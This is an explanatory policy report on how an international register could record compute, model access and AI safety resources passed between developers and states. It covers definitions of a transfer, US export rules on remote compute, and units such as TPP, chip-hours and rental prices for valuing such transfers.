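# International reporting of compute, model access and safety resources passed between AI developers and states

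## Background: what moves between AI developers and states, and why record it

AI developers, chip makers, firms that rent out computing power, and governments supply one another with chips, computing time, permission to use or test AI models, and money, staff and tools for making AI safer. Some of these transfers are ordinary sales, while others are gifts, loans or parts of a diplomatic bargain. Under international reporting, the parties would record each transfer in a common format in a register, a standing collection kept by one body. Governments have long filed similar reports on development aid and arms exports. For AI, the idea is mostly still a proposal, though parts of it exist in export rules, donors' annual reports and plans for a United Nations fund.

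### Chips, data centres, weights and access

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which the model processes huge amounts of data and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Training requires specialised chips, most often graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. The processing power used to train or run models is called compute. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites estimates that training used $78 million worth of compute for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

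Few companies can make such chips. The American firm Nvidia dominates their design, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines that print the circuits. The chips then go into data centres, buildings that supply thousands of them with power, cooling and fast connections. A data centre's owner can use the chips or rent them out over the internet, an arrangement called cloud computing. A developer in Nairobi can train a model on chips on another continent without any hardware crossing a border (remote compute). Some cloud firms give customers direct virtual use of the machines, while others provide ready-made tools that run on them. Either way, the provider can expand, reduce or end the service at any time, whereas a chip seller has no such control over chips it has sold.

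Access to models also comes in degrees. Most people use a model through an application such as ChatGPT. A company that wants to build its own product on the model uses an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send requests to the developer's computers. In both cases the weights stay with the developer. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough compute can run and modify the model, and no one can recall the copies. Nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2. Dennis and colleagues report that by early 2025 people in more than 150 countries had downloaded such models hundreds of millions of times.

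### Who supplies whom

Firms sell chips, cloud services and model access to governments, and the terms of these sales have become a political matter. At a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, argued that states must be able to switch off the models they buy, as a condition of sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). States also supply firms with subsidies, loans and time on public supercomputers.

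Support between states looks more like conventional aid. Germany's development agency, for instance, trains foreign officials in AI governance. Firms also work with foreign firms. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, planned an innovation lab in Nairobi for local entrepreneurs and organisations as part of a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya.

Many deals run in more than one direction, which makes them awkward to record. Dennis and colleagues cite the Export-Import Bank of the United States, a government lender, which between January 2020 and September 2023 authorised nearly $8 million in financing for foreign buyers of American AI technology. The state provides the credit, and the firm provides the product and receives the money. The lender, seller and buyer could each report the same $8 million, and adding their reports together would count it three times.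 The chip agreements between the United States and Gulf states mix companies and governments in a similar way.

### Three families of shared goods

Dennis and colleagues write about benefit sharing, a narrower class than transfers in general. They define it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and wider social benefits, and they sort the options for sharing by the stage of production at which it happens.

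The first category is development resources, which are compute, technical talent, data, and knowledge of how to train models. Governments might pool chips and let outside researchers apply for time on them, or a donor might pay a start-up's cloud bill. For skills, a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building had 27 centres in five regions by November 2026, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Efforts to share hardware are less advanced. Participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of GPUs to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but so far this has not gone beyond a proposal.

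A second option is to share access to finished systems by making them cheaper to run, subsidising certain users, or charging less in poorer countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. In one recent example of wider access, signatories of the Hamburg Declaration, a 2025 statement on responsible AI for development, report deploying open-source models for 61 African languages, according to BMZ Digital's *Artificial Intelligence for the SDGs* (2026).

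The remaining family is financial proceeds, meaning a share of AI companies' profits, or of the taxes on them, paid out internationally. It is the least practised of the families. Companies in the AI supply chain, including Microsoft, spend part of their profits on social causes through corporate social responsibility programmes, but larger commitments are either still proposals or in doubt. The Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019, would have AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns, with anything above it to go to a non-profit. When Dennis and colleagues wrote in early 2025, OpenAI was reportedly planning to drop this model, and they knew of no other company in the supply chain whose structure obliged it to distribute profits above a threshold.

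Recipients can spend cash on anything, but the usefulness of in-kind transfers, meaning goods or services, depends on what else the recipient has. Free computing time does little for a university without engineers, and cheap model access does little for the third of humanity that is still offline. So even an accurate record of what arrived may not show whether anyone benefited.

Deliberate sharing may also turn out to be redundant. Dennis and colleagues take this possibility seriously because the price of using models has fallen fast and capable open models reach most countries through the market. This weakens the case for subsidies, but it weakens the case for records much less, because a sale changes who can use a chip or a model just as a gift does.

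### The proposed UN fund

The United Nations wants to organise part of this flow. In September 2024 the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a UN expert group, recommended a global fund that would "put a floor under the AI divide". Member states then asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for voluntary financing options. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page tracks this request with a single milestone, the submission of a report. Guterres submitted the report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966), in July 2025.

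Guterres's survey of existing funding begins with large announcements from early 2025. A summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund, and the European Union launched 200 billion euros of investment in AI and related initiatives. Guterres cautioned that many of the details were preliminary and that several announcements had no clear source of funds. Even if the African fund could reach all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, 10 of them among the least developed countries, might still not be covered by any recent announcement. The UN's own funding mechanisms have trouble raising private money, have little expertise in AI, and do not always fund anyone beyond UN bodies. As announcements multiply, funders risk competing and duplicating one another's work, with no shared understanding of which measures close the gaps.

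The fund he outlined would start with $1 billion to $3 billion, mainly from governments and philanthropies. Over two to four years, it would bring a group of the least equipped countries up to a minimum level of skills, compute, data and models, together with a national AI strategy. The fund would make contributions and decisions public and assess changes in countries' AI capability and use in an annual report. But its financial reports would give only overall spending, so an outsider could not use them to trace how much of a given contribution had reached a given ministry.

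Two companion proposals in the United Nations document come closer to a register. One is a platform where funders would share upcoming commitments every quarter and agree on common measures of results. The other is a service that would match in-kind help, such as free or discounted computing credits, with countries that ask for it. Both would gather information that a register needs, but Guterres proposed them for coordination and did not ask both the giver and the recipient to report each delivery.

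The fund has moved slowly. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres named a target of $3 billion, the top of his earlier range, which he said was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). In July he told an audience in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). In late November allAfrica still described it as something he "has proposed", and his term ends in December. The Bridgetown summit's closing statement sought about $3 billion in initial pledges but named no donors and contained no firm financial commitments (Berliner Zeitung, *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*).

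Some partial records of AI support exist. The UN has compiled an overview of financing announcements for AI capacity-building from 2020 to 2025. The Digital Cooperation Fund (2026), a UN fund that dates from 2023 and is separate from the proposed fund, publishes annual reports on its activities, including an open-source week with more than 1,000 participants from 75 countries. The Hamburg signatories' own figures show over 256,000 people trained in AI skills. These records are hard to add up because they variously count announcements, participants and trainees.

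### Four purposes of a record

The most obvious reason to keep a record is to check that promised benefits arrived. Dennis and colleagues point to the history of foreign aid, where the UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, but only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that in 2023. They expect potential recipients to be sceptical of promises from leading AI states and companies. International commitments also often have no court to enforce them.

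Reporting also helps track the build-up of AI capability. Compute is among the scarcest inputs to advanced AI, so a record of where it goes gives some warning of who could train a powerful model. That warning matters to rivals and to anyone who fears that more competitors at the frontier will mean less time for safety testing.

A record could also help detect diversion, in which a resource goes to a user or use other than the declared one. Dennis and colleagues worry that malicious actors could use shared resources for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they list reporting requirements among the possible safeguards. Finally, a record could help account for aid. A donor government wants credit for what it gave, and its taxpayers and the recipient have an interest in that figure not being inflated.

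These purposes require different data, as a hypothetical example shows. A cloud company promises a foreign university $10 million in computing credits over two years. At a list price of $2.50 for an hour on one chip, the credits buy 4 million chip-hours. Providing the service costs the company $6 million, and the company's home government refunds half of that.

Checking delivery requires the promise, the hours the university actually used, and the university's own confirmation. Total hours are close to useless for assessing capability. The same 4 million chip-hours could come from about 230 chips running for two years or about 5,500 running together for a month, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to train a large model. To assess capability, the record must show the type of chip, how many ran at once and for how long.

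Neither set of figures would expose diversion. The hours could be correct even if a third party did the computing through the university's account. Detecting this requires knowing who the users were and roughly what they ran. For aid accounting, the hours hardly matter compared with who bore the cost. The public contribution is $3 million, though the figure in a press release would probably be $10 million.

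The data also differ in sensitivity. A university may be happy to have the size of its grant published. A cloud company probably won't want to publish its customers' activity, and a government may treat the size of its largest chip clusters as secret. A single public table is therefore unlikely to serve all four purposes.

How much a record can achieve also depends on whether verification or control accompanies the reporting. Reporting means a party states what it gave or received. Verification means someone checks that statement against evidence the reporting party does not control. Control means an authority decides whether a transfer may go ahead or continue.

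Public debate often confuses reporting, verification and control. The Hamburg signatories' figures are reporting. The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026. Its title mentions control, but one of its requests is that UN members explore an institution able to "enable verification", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). American limits on chip exports to China are control by the supplier's government. Mottley's off switch would be control by the recipient.

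## What counts as a transfer

We propose defining a transfer as a change in who can use or control a resource, from one identified party to another, whether by sale, loan or gift. Export laws use other terms, which governments wrote for other purposes. The way to judge any definition is to apply it to real deals and check whether the results make sense.

### The parts of an entry

If a South Korean cloud firm lent 400 chips to Ghana's health ministry for two years, an entry in a register would list the giver, the recipient, the resource and the terms. It would also describe what changed in the use or control of the chips, and give the dates of the commitment, the delivery and the end of the loan.

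Unless the reports name the giver, nobody can match the ministry's report to the firm's. If the South Korean government pays the firm for the loan, both will want the credit, so the entry has to state separately who supplied the chips and who paid. Otherwise the register may count the loan twice and show 800 chips.

If an entry such as "400 chips for West Africa" has no named recipient, no specific party can confirm that the chips arrived. Diversion also becomes impossible to detect, because nobody has declared who will use them. An entry needs a description of the resource as well as its value, since "$5 million of AI support" could mean chips, consultants or subscriptions.

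Whether something counts as a transfer depends mostly on whether use or control of a resource changes. Without this requirement, a register would count memoranda of understanding and a firm's movements of chips between its own buildings. The requirement also means that a register includes some deals in which no object moves, and most disagreements about the definition are about these deals.

The terms are the price, the duration, the conditions and any right to take the resource back. Without them, a loan can be mistaken for a gift, or a gift for a sale. A register needs delivery dates as well as commitment dates, because otherwise it counts chips that have only been promised. It needs the commitment dates to show which promises were not kept. The end date is easy to forget, but if the ministry returns the chips and nobody records it, Ghana's total will permanently be 400 too high.

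### Owner, host, operator and user

The owner, operator and user of a chip can be in three different countries, and the chip itself in a fourth. For example, a Dutch leasing company might own chips in a data centre in Malaysia that a Singaporean cloud firm operates, while a Brazilian bank trains a model on them. One could reasonably say that any of the four countries "has" these chips.

Each role carries different powers. The owner can sell the chips and collects the rent. Malaysia can tax, inspect or seize them, whatever the contracts say. The operator decides who logs in and can stop a job halfway. The bank has the least control over the hardware, but it keeps the trained model after its contract ends.

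The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers most US export controls, ran into the same problem with its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide framework for chip exports that it issued in January 2025 but never enforced. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that BIS recognised in the rule that different parties may own the data centre, guard the building, own the chips, secure the computer systems and use the compute. Using four roles simplifies that list but is probably enough for a register.

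Each entry should have four country fields, one for each role, and mark which role changed hands. If the Brazilian bank leaves and an Indian hospital rents the same chips, the new entry records a transfer of use to India and keeps the Netherlands, Malaysia and Singapore in the other three fields. Totals make sense only within one role, because adding the chips that Dutch firms own to the chips located in Malaysia would count these machines twice.

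### Seven hard cases

Applied to the deals most likely to cause arguments, the definition gives these results.

| Case | Record it? | As what | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped to a US-owned data centre abroad | Yes | Sale to the US firm, or a relocation if it already owned them | United States; the other country appears only as host |
| Computing time rented by a firm with a foreign parent | Yes | Remote compute | Parent's country when assessing capability; the firm's own country when accounting for aid |
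| Release of open weights | In a separate list | Publication | No country |
| Purchase at market price | Yes | Sale | Buyer's country |
| Free computing credits | Yes | In-kind gift, delivered as the recipient uses it | Recipient's country |
| Loan of chips with a remote off switch | Yes | Loan, naming whoever holds the switch | Borrower's country as user, lender's as owner |
| A state's equity stake in a developer | Only if model access, compute or safety money comes with it | Otherwise a note of changed ownership | Country of whoever receives the access, compute or money |

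If an American cloud firm installed new chips in its own data centre near Jakarta, trade statistics would show an Indonesian import, yet no Indonesian could use the chips until someone there rented them. The register would then get a second entry, for remote compute supplied to Indonesia. US law now makes a similar distinction. Since November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia and several other countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. For Indonesia and four of the others, they don't need one if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier files reports.

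It is harder to assign a transfer to a country when the recipient has a foreign parent company. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS treated a company as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, even if the company itself was elsewhere. That is the right approach for tracking capability, since a parent can usually direct how its subsidiary uses a cluster, but not for a development agency. If a Chinese company's Kenyan subsidiary receives computing time to train Kenyan engineers, the benefit is mostly in Kenya. Counting by parent also means that a takeover could change a country's totals even though no chips had moved. The register should therefore record both the recipient's own country and its parent's, so that users can choose the one that suits their purpose. This looks feasible, because the monthly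 reports that BIS now requires for some shipments already list the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination and the end users separately, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Releasing a model's weights openly does not meet the definition of a transfer because the release has no identified recipient. A register that counted open releases would have to record each one as a transfer to every country where somebody downloaded it, and such entries would soon outnumber the rest. A dated list of releases is more useful. A developer does make a transfer when it privately gives a closed model's weights to a named ministry, or sends engineers there to install an open model. US export law no longer has a category for weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed the control on them.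 That control had covered only the most advanced closed models.

An ordinary purchase should count as a transfer, even though it is also trade and could be left to customs data. Leaving purchases out would hide the build-up of any state or firm rich enough to pay full price, and a small discount would decide whether a thousand chips appear in the register at all. The register should record the price in the terms, so that an aid accountant can see that the sale included no aid.

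Recording a grant of free cloud credits as a commitment, and the hours used as delivery, avoids counting computing that never took place. A university can use the credits from the day its account opens, but the cloud firm can still cut off the service and credits often have an expiry date, so unused credits are closer to a promise than to delivered compute.

When chips are lent with an off switch, the borrower can use them but doesn't have final control. In that respect the loan is more like remote compute than a sale, even though the chips are in the borrower's building. The entry must name who controls the switch, because it may be someone other than the lender, such as the chip maker. If that party uses the switch, the transfer ends that day, whatever end date the contract gives.

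Equity stakes are the case most likely to mislead, because buying shares in a developer doesn't by itself transfer its resources. If a Gulf state's investment fund buys 5% of an American developer, the fund still can't use the developer's chips or see its weights. If the deal also reserves computing time for the state, that part is a transfer and needs its own entry. A majority stake may give the state control of the whole company, and everything the company holds would then have a new ultimate parent. The register should note the change of ownership on the company's record, but not record thousands of new chip transfers.

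### The dispute over remote compute

American officials have given different answers over the years on whether anything passes to a company when it rents time on chips in someone else's data centre. Their disagreement is the best available test of the definition.

BIS long advised that a firm providing computing capacity exports nothing, because it is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this guidance and notes how widely the industry relied on it. An export under US law doesn't have to cross a border. Friling Law's *When Digital Access Becomes An Export* (2026) explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export". The BIS guidance is consistent with this rule, because a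 deemed export gives the person the technology itself, while someone who rents compute receives only the results of the calculations.

A BIS rule of October 2023 required a licence to send advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The rule did not specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. Akin's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* (2024) noted that corrections in April 2024 did not address further controls on rented computing. Chinese companies were meanwhile able to rent capacity abroad, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). In January 2026, BIS partly addressed remote access with a licensing policy for some chip exports to China, which made screening out unauthorised remote users a condition of the hardware licence (Federal Register, 2026).

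Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, the owner or operator of a data centre abroad needs a licence if the centre starts to supply large amounts of compute to companies from China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips arrived years earlier. BIS classes the change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", a term in export law for a change within one foreign country. Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule applies even to a holder of the chips who had no part in the original sale.

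A data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, might use its 2,000 advanced chips to serve Malaysian banks in March, then rent all of them to a company from Beijing in April. The chips would have the same owner and operator and would stay in the same racks. Under a definition based on hardware, this would not be a transfer. Under the new US rule, it would be a transfer that requires permission. The four roles can describe this case because one of them, the user, has changed.

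BIS calls its new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and BIS (2026) says in its press release that the aim is to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. The policy argument is that a company that trains a model on rented chips ends up with the same model as one that owns them. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over cloud access, but Congress never passed the bill. That support suggests that BIS once thought it needed a new law.

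The dispute over earlier deployments is more bitter. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where a Chinese company receives the chips itself. Holland & Knight report that BIS reads "for an entity" to include cases where such a company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that it invites firms that broke the requirement to report themselves. An article in the National Law Review (2026) treats this as a retroactive ban on conduct that had appeared lawful, and Morrison Foerster call the agency's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". As late as June 2026, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) told clients that, until further notice, genuine data centre operators acting within the rules need not stop using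 their chips because of the May guidance.

BIS's two positions are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the old guidance was about the firm that provides computing as a service and the 2023 rule was about the firm that ships the chips. The data centre can export nothing to its Chinese customer even if the seller shipped the chips for that customer. If a single Chinese company had booked most of the data centre before the chips arrived, it would be natural to say they were shipped "for" that company. It still seems unfair to blame sellers for missing a 50% test that BIS had not spelled out in the rule.

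A register would rest on an agreement among its members, so it would not need to settle the American legal question. It could count remote compute as a transfer of use without claiming that the chips had moved. According to the National Law Review, the new US control does not by its terms cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. The Beijing company could therefore rent the same chips in Virginia without triggering the control, but a register based on use would count that rental just as it would count one in Johor.

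The dispute over the 2023 wording also shows why members who widen a register's definition should apply the change from a stated date. Otherwise, members who reported honestly are in breach for past years, and a jump in the totals may reflect only the new wording.

### Narrow or broad

The case for a narrow definition is mainly practical. A register that covered only chips and weights passing to a new holder would give the parties little to dispute, since a shipment of chips has a consignee, a date and usually a customs record. Rented compute is harder to record because customers come and go and capacity shifts between them by the hour. Establishing who is really using it means checking who owns the customer and whom it works for. The American rule requires chip sellers to ask data centres about their customers' owners, and it can still cover a customer from a permitted country if that customer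 trains models for a Chinese company. The law firm Holland & Knight expects a significant new compliance burden across the industry. Ministries in poorer countries would find such enquiries even harder.

A broad definition is also hard to limit. If renting a chip counts, then perhaps using a model that runs on the chip should count too, and then a consultant's report written with that model. China's government has already moved in this direction. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including certain large models provided as services, and required exporters to register exports of the listed technologies immediately, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Akin adds that it remains unsettled which activities exporters must register.

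However, a narrow definition makes reporting easy to avoid. If only shipments count, a supplier can rent out the chips and report nothing. There is some evidence from the chip trade that business does shift in this way. The National Law Review describes how, as the US tightened its controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced American chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers. This evidence is only suggestive, because the article says smugglers probably took some of the chips into China as well, and import figures don't distinguish those from the chips used in local data centres. Firms also have a much stronger motive to evade a ban than a reporting requirement, but a government that wanted to conceal a build-up of AI capability would have enough motive to avoid reporting.

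Donors that want credit for generosity, by contrast, gain from a broad definition because it lets them list training days, discounts and trial accounts alongside actual computing power.

The better compromise is to define transfers broadly and leave out the small ones. If a rule ignored rented compute, large users could avoid reporting by renting, whereas a minimum size applies to every form of transfer. Parties could still get around a minimum by splitting one large deal into many small ones. The American rule counts data centres together if they work as a single pool, and a register would similarly have to add up everything that goes to the same ultimate parent. To do that, it would need to measure chip shipments and rented time in comparable units.

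## Units for measuring a compute transfer

There are at least six plausible units for a compute transfer: the number of chips, total processing performance (TPP), chip-hours, operations performed, electrical power and money. The choice of unit can greatly change how deals compare. Suppose a cloud firm sells 1,000 chips to one ministry and lends 1,000 identical chips to another for a month. The two deals are equal in number of chips, but if the chips last six years, the first ministry gets 73 times as many chip-hours.

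The number of chips, their TPP and the power they draw are stocks, meaning amounts that someone holds or can use on a given date. Chip-hours and operations are flows, which accumulate over a period. One chip-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. Money can measure either a stock (the price of the chips) or a flow (the rent). TPP is a speed, but it counts as a stock because it describes the chip whether or not the chip is running, as horsepower describes an engine.

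Even a count of chips can be ambiguous. In October 2026 a provider in eastern China offered 128 "units" of the H100, a widely used data-centre GPU from 2022, for 84,000 yuan per unit per month, or 14.58 yuan per GPU-hour, according to SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. The two prices agree only if each unit is a server with eight chips, so the offer was for 1,024 chips.

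### Total processing performance

A count also treats old and new chips alike. TPP corrects for this, at least in part. In its 2023 rule on advanced chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The basic step in AI computing is the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of these steps per second. The formula includes a 2 because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied.

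NVIDIA lists a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers for the fastest version of the H100. According to a footnote in its datasheet, this speed relies on sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero in specially prepared models. Without sparsity, the chip is half as fast. TPP counts only "dense" calculations, which don't use sparsity, so the H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The chip handles 16-bit numbers half as fast as 8-bit numbers, and TPP includes the bit length so that both speeds give the same result.

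According to NVIDIA, the Rubin GPU, current in late 2026, performs 17,500 trillion dense operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 17,500 by the bit length gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 140,000. The November 2026 US rule on remote access requires some data centres to have a licence above 12 million TPP, which is equivalent to about 86 Rubin GPUs or a larger number of less powerful chips.

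| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips needed for 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Rubin | 17,500 | 140,000 | 86 |

The H100 figure agrees with The Vanguard USA's (2026) estimate of about 750 chips. Rubin GPUs come in racks of 72, so 86 of them fill slightly more than one rack. NVIDIA and a partner intend to use 27,500 Rubins in a planned national AI facility in Japan. These Rubins have the same total TPP as about 243,000 H100s.

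Anyone who mistakenly used the sparse speeds from the product pages would calculate that only 379 H100s or 60 Rubins reach 12 million TPP. A register would have to specify dense figures, as the US rule does.

TPP can also overstate how much faster one chip is than another, because the US rule uses the highest value when a chip's TPP differs between number formats. By TPP, a Rubin is nearly nine times as powerful as an H100, but it would be only about four times as fast for a ministry whose software needs 16-bit numbers.

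TPP also leaves out memory and networking. A chip often has to wait for data from its memory, particularly when a model is generating text. A Rubin reads its memory less than six times as fast as an H100, so its lead on such work is smaller than its lead in TPP. The January 2026 US licensing policy for chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, combined a TPP limit of 21,000 with a separate limit on memory speed. It also requires an independent laboratory to check the chips' memory capacity and the speed of their connections to other chips.

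The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 but larger and faster memory. Between January and October 2026, rental prices rose by 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites the data firm Ornn Data. Customers may be paying for the memory, which TPP doesn't measure, although a shortage of H200s could also explain the difference.

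Networking matters most for training large models, because the chips must constantly exchange results. A thousand H100s in one well-connected cluster are far more useful for training than a thousand spread across 125 sites, even though both groups have the same total TPP. The record should therefore state whether the chips can work together.

### A thousand H100s for thirty days

Suppose a cloud firm gives a ministry exclusive use of 1,000 H100s for 30 days. The stock at the ministry's disposal is 15.8 million TPP. The flow is:

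1,000 chips × 30 days × 24 hours = 720,000 chip-hours

The number of operations depends on what the ministry does with the chips. At its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second. Real programs run well below the peak because the chips spend time waiting for data. If the ministry achieves 40% of it, an assumption for this example, then over the 2,592,000 seconds in 30 days the chips perform:

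1,000 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁴ operations

The total would halve if the chips achieved only 20% of their peak speed, and double if they used 8-bit numbers and achieved 40% of the higher 8-bit peak. If the ministry never logged in, the total would be zero, but the firm could truthfully report providing 720,000 chip-hours.

Idle time is common even among paying customers. A call-centre consultancy that rented a server with four H200s needed five attempts to get its AI model running stably, and each attempt took 10 to 15 minutes to load, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim*. The provider charged for the server whether or not it was in use. A ministry with few engineers could lose days this way, so a register should record both the hours provided and the hours used.

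Electrical power is easier for outsiders to check, because large data centres need grid connections and cooling. The ministry's chips draw up to 700 watts each, which comes to 700 kilowatts in total, or 504 megawatt-hours over the month, excluding cooling and other equipment. But power is a poor measure of computing because newer chips do more per watt. NVIDIA estimates that a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubins, which provide 5.6 billion TPP. With H100s, the same site would provide at most 2.3 billion TPP, even if all its power went to the chips.

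Operations measure the computing actually done, but the same number of operations achieves more over time as developers find ways to train equally good models with fewer. If, for illustration, the number required halved every year, 10²⁴ operations in 2028 would achieve what took 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026. The real rate varies from task to task. Chip-hours and TPP have the same weakness. A register should keep the quantities as recorded, along with their dates, so that analysts can make their own adjustments.

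### What the month is worth

A firm that donates compute could value it at the cost of the chips, the market rental price or the firm's own list price. The choice can change the total by a factor of almost 20.

The purchase price is a reasonable starting point for measuring cost. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives a price of $25,000 to $35,000 per card in July 2026. If a $30,000 card loses value evenly over six years, a common accounting assumption, each hour costs $0.57. The firm's full cost is higher because it also includes servers, networking, buildings, electricity and staff.

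*GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the market rent of an H100 at $2.82 an hour in mid-November 2026. The index combines prices from cloud providers with surveys of contracts. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a similar price in October for completed transactions and a median of $3.53 for advertised offers.

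List prices are much higher. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) puts Google Cloud's list price at about $11.06 per H100-hour in July. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charges $6.88 for use without a long-term commitment, according to a separate IntuitionLabs article.

| Basis | Price per chip-hour | Value of 720,000 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cards alone, over six years | $0.57 | $0.41 million |
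| Completed transactions | $2.74 | $1.97 million |
| SemiAnalysis index | $2.82 | $2.03 million |
| Median advertised price | $3.53 | $2.54 million |
| AWS list price | $6.88 | $4.95 million |
| Google Cloud list price | $11.06 | $7.96 million |

Market rent is the best basis for comparing gifts from different firms because it doesn't depend on each firm's accounts or price list, but much of the evidence for it is private. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that most rentals are under negotiated contracts of at least six months, and that buyers may not pay the posted prices. SemiAnalysis also arranges some of these deals, so it isn't a fully independent source.

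The futures market may eventually provide a public reference price. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) planned to launch contracts in October, each representing a month's rent of one H100. The ministry's gift would equal 1,000 of these contracts. By September it was clear that regulators would not approve the contracts in time, according to The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*.

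Cost is still the better measure of what the giver sacrificed, but it depends on accounting choices and on what else the firm could have done with the chips. If the firm assumes the cards last four years, they alone cost $616,000 for the month instead of $411,000. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, lending them costs little beyond electricity. But in early 2026, when providers had sold out of on-demand chips, the firm would have had to turn away a paying customer and lose close to the market rent.

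Prices also change over time. In the second half of 2023 the SemiAnalysis index averaged $6.62 an hour, so the $2.03 million in the example would have bought only about 307,000 chip-hours. A register kept in dollars would list the two gifts as equal, although the later one provided more than twice as much computing. Rents on one-year contracts fell from roughly $3 in 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. The sources disagree about 2026 as a whole. Ornn Data's figures show a rise of more than a third by October, but the SemiAnalysis index was $2.82 in both January and November.

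The price also depends on the terms, so a gift of interruptible computing shouldn't count at the full rate. The call-centre consultancy's server cost $18.37 an hour on demand but $9.19 on terms that let the provider take it back at any time, which the provider did within minutes of the last test.

### Which unit for which purpose

Chip-hours, listed separately for each chip model, are the best unit for checking whether a promise of compute was kept. The giver's system logs them, the recipient can confirm them, and neither has to disclose what the chips were calculating.

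The most useful figure for tracking capability is the total TPP that a recipient can use at one time, along with the chips' memory speed and whether they form a single cluster. With this figure, bought and rented chips can also be added together when a register has a minimum size for reporting. Chip-hours can't replace it, because they don't show how many chips ran at once. The number of operations is better for estimating how large a model someone has trained, but probably only the user knows the true number. Power is mainly useful as a cross-check. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose both their GPU imports and their power use, which would allow this check.

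Aid accounting requires transfers to be valued in money. The most informative entry would give the compute's market value, its cost to the giver and anything the recipient paid. A register could adapt the rules donors already have for valuing gifts in kind.

A register can cover all these purposes without requiring every unit. If the parties report the chip model, the number of chips, the dates and the hours used, anyone can calculate the TPP and the maximum power from published specifications. If officials later revise the TPP formula, analysts can recalculate the old entries. Nobody can work out the price from the hardware, so the parties have to state it and explain its basis.

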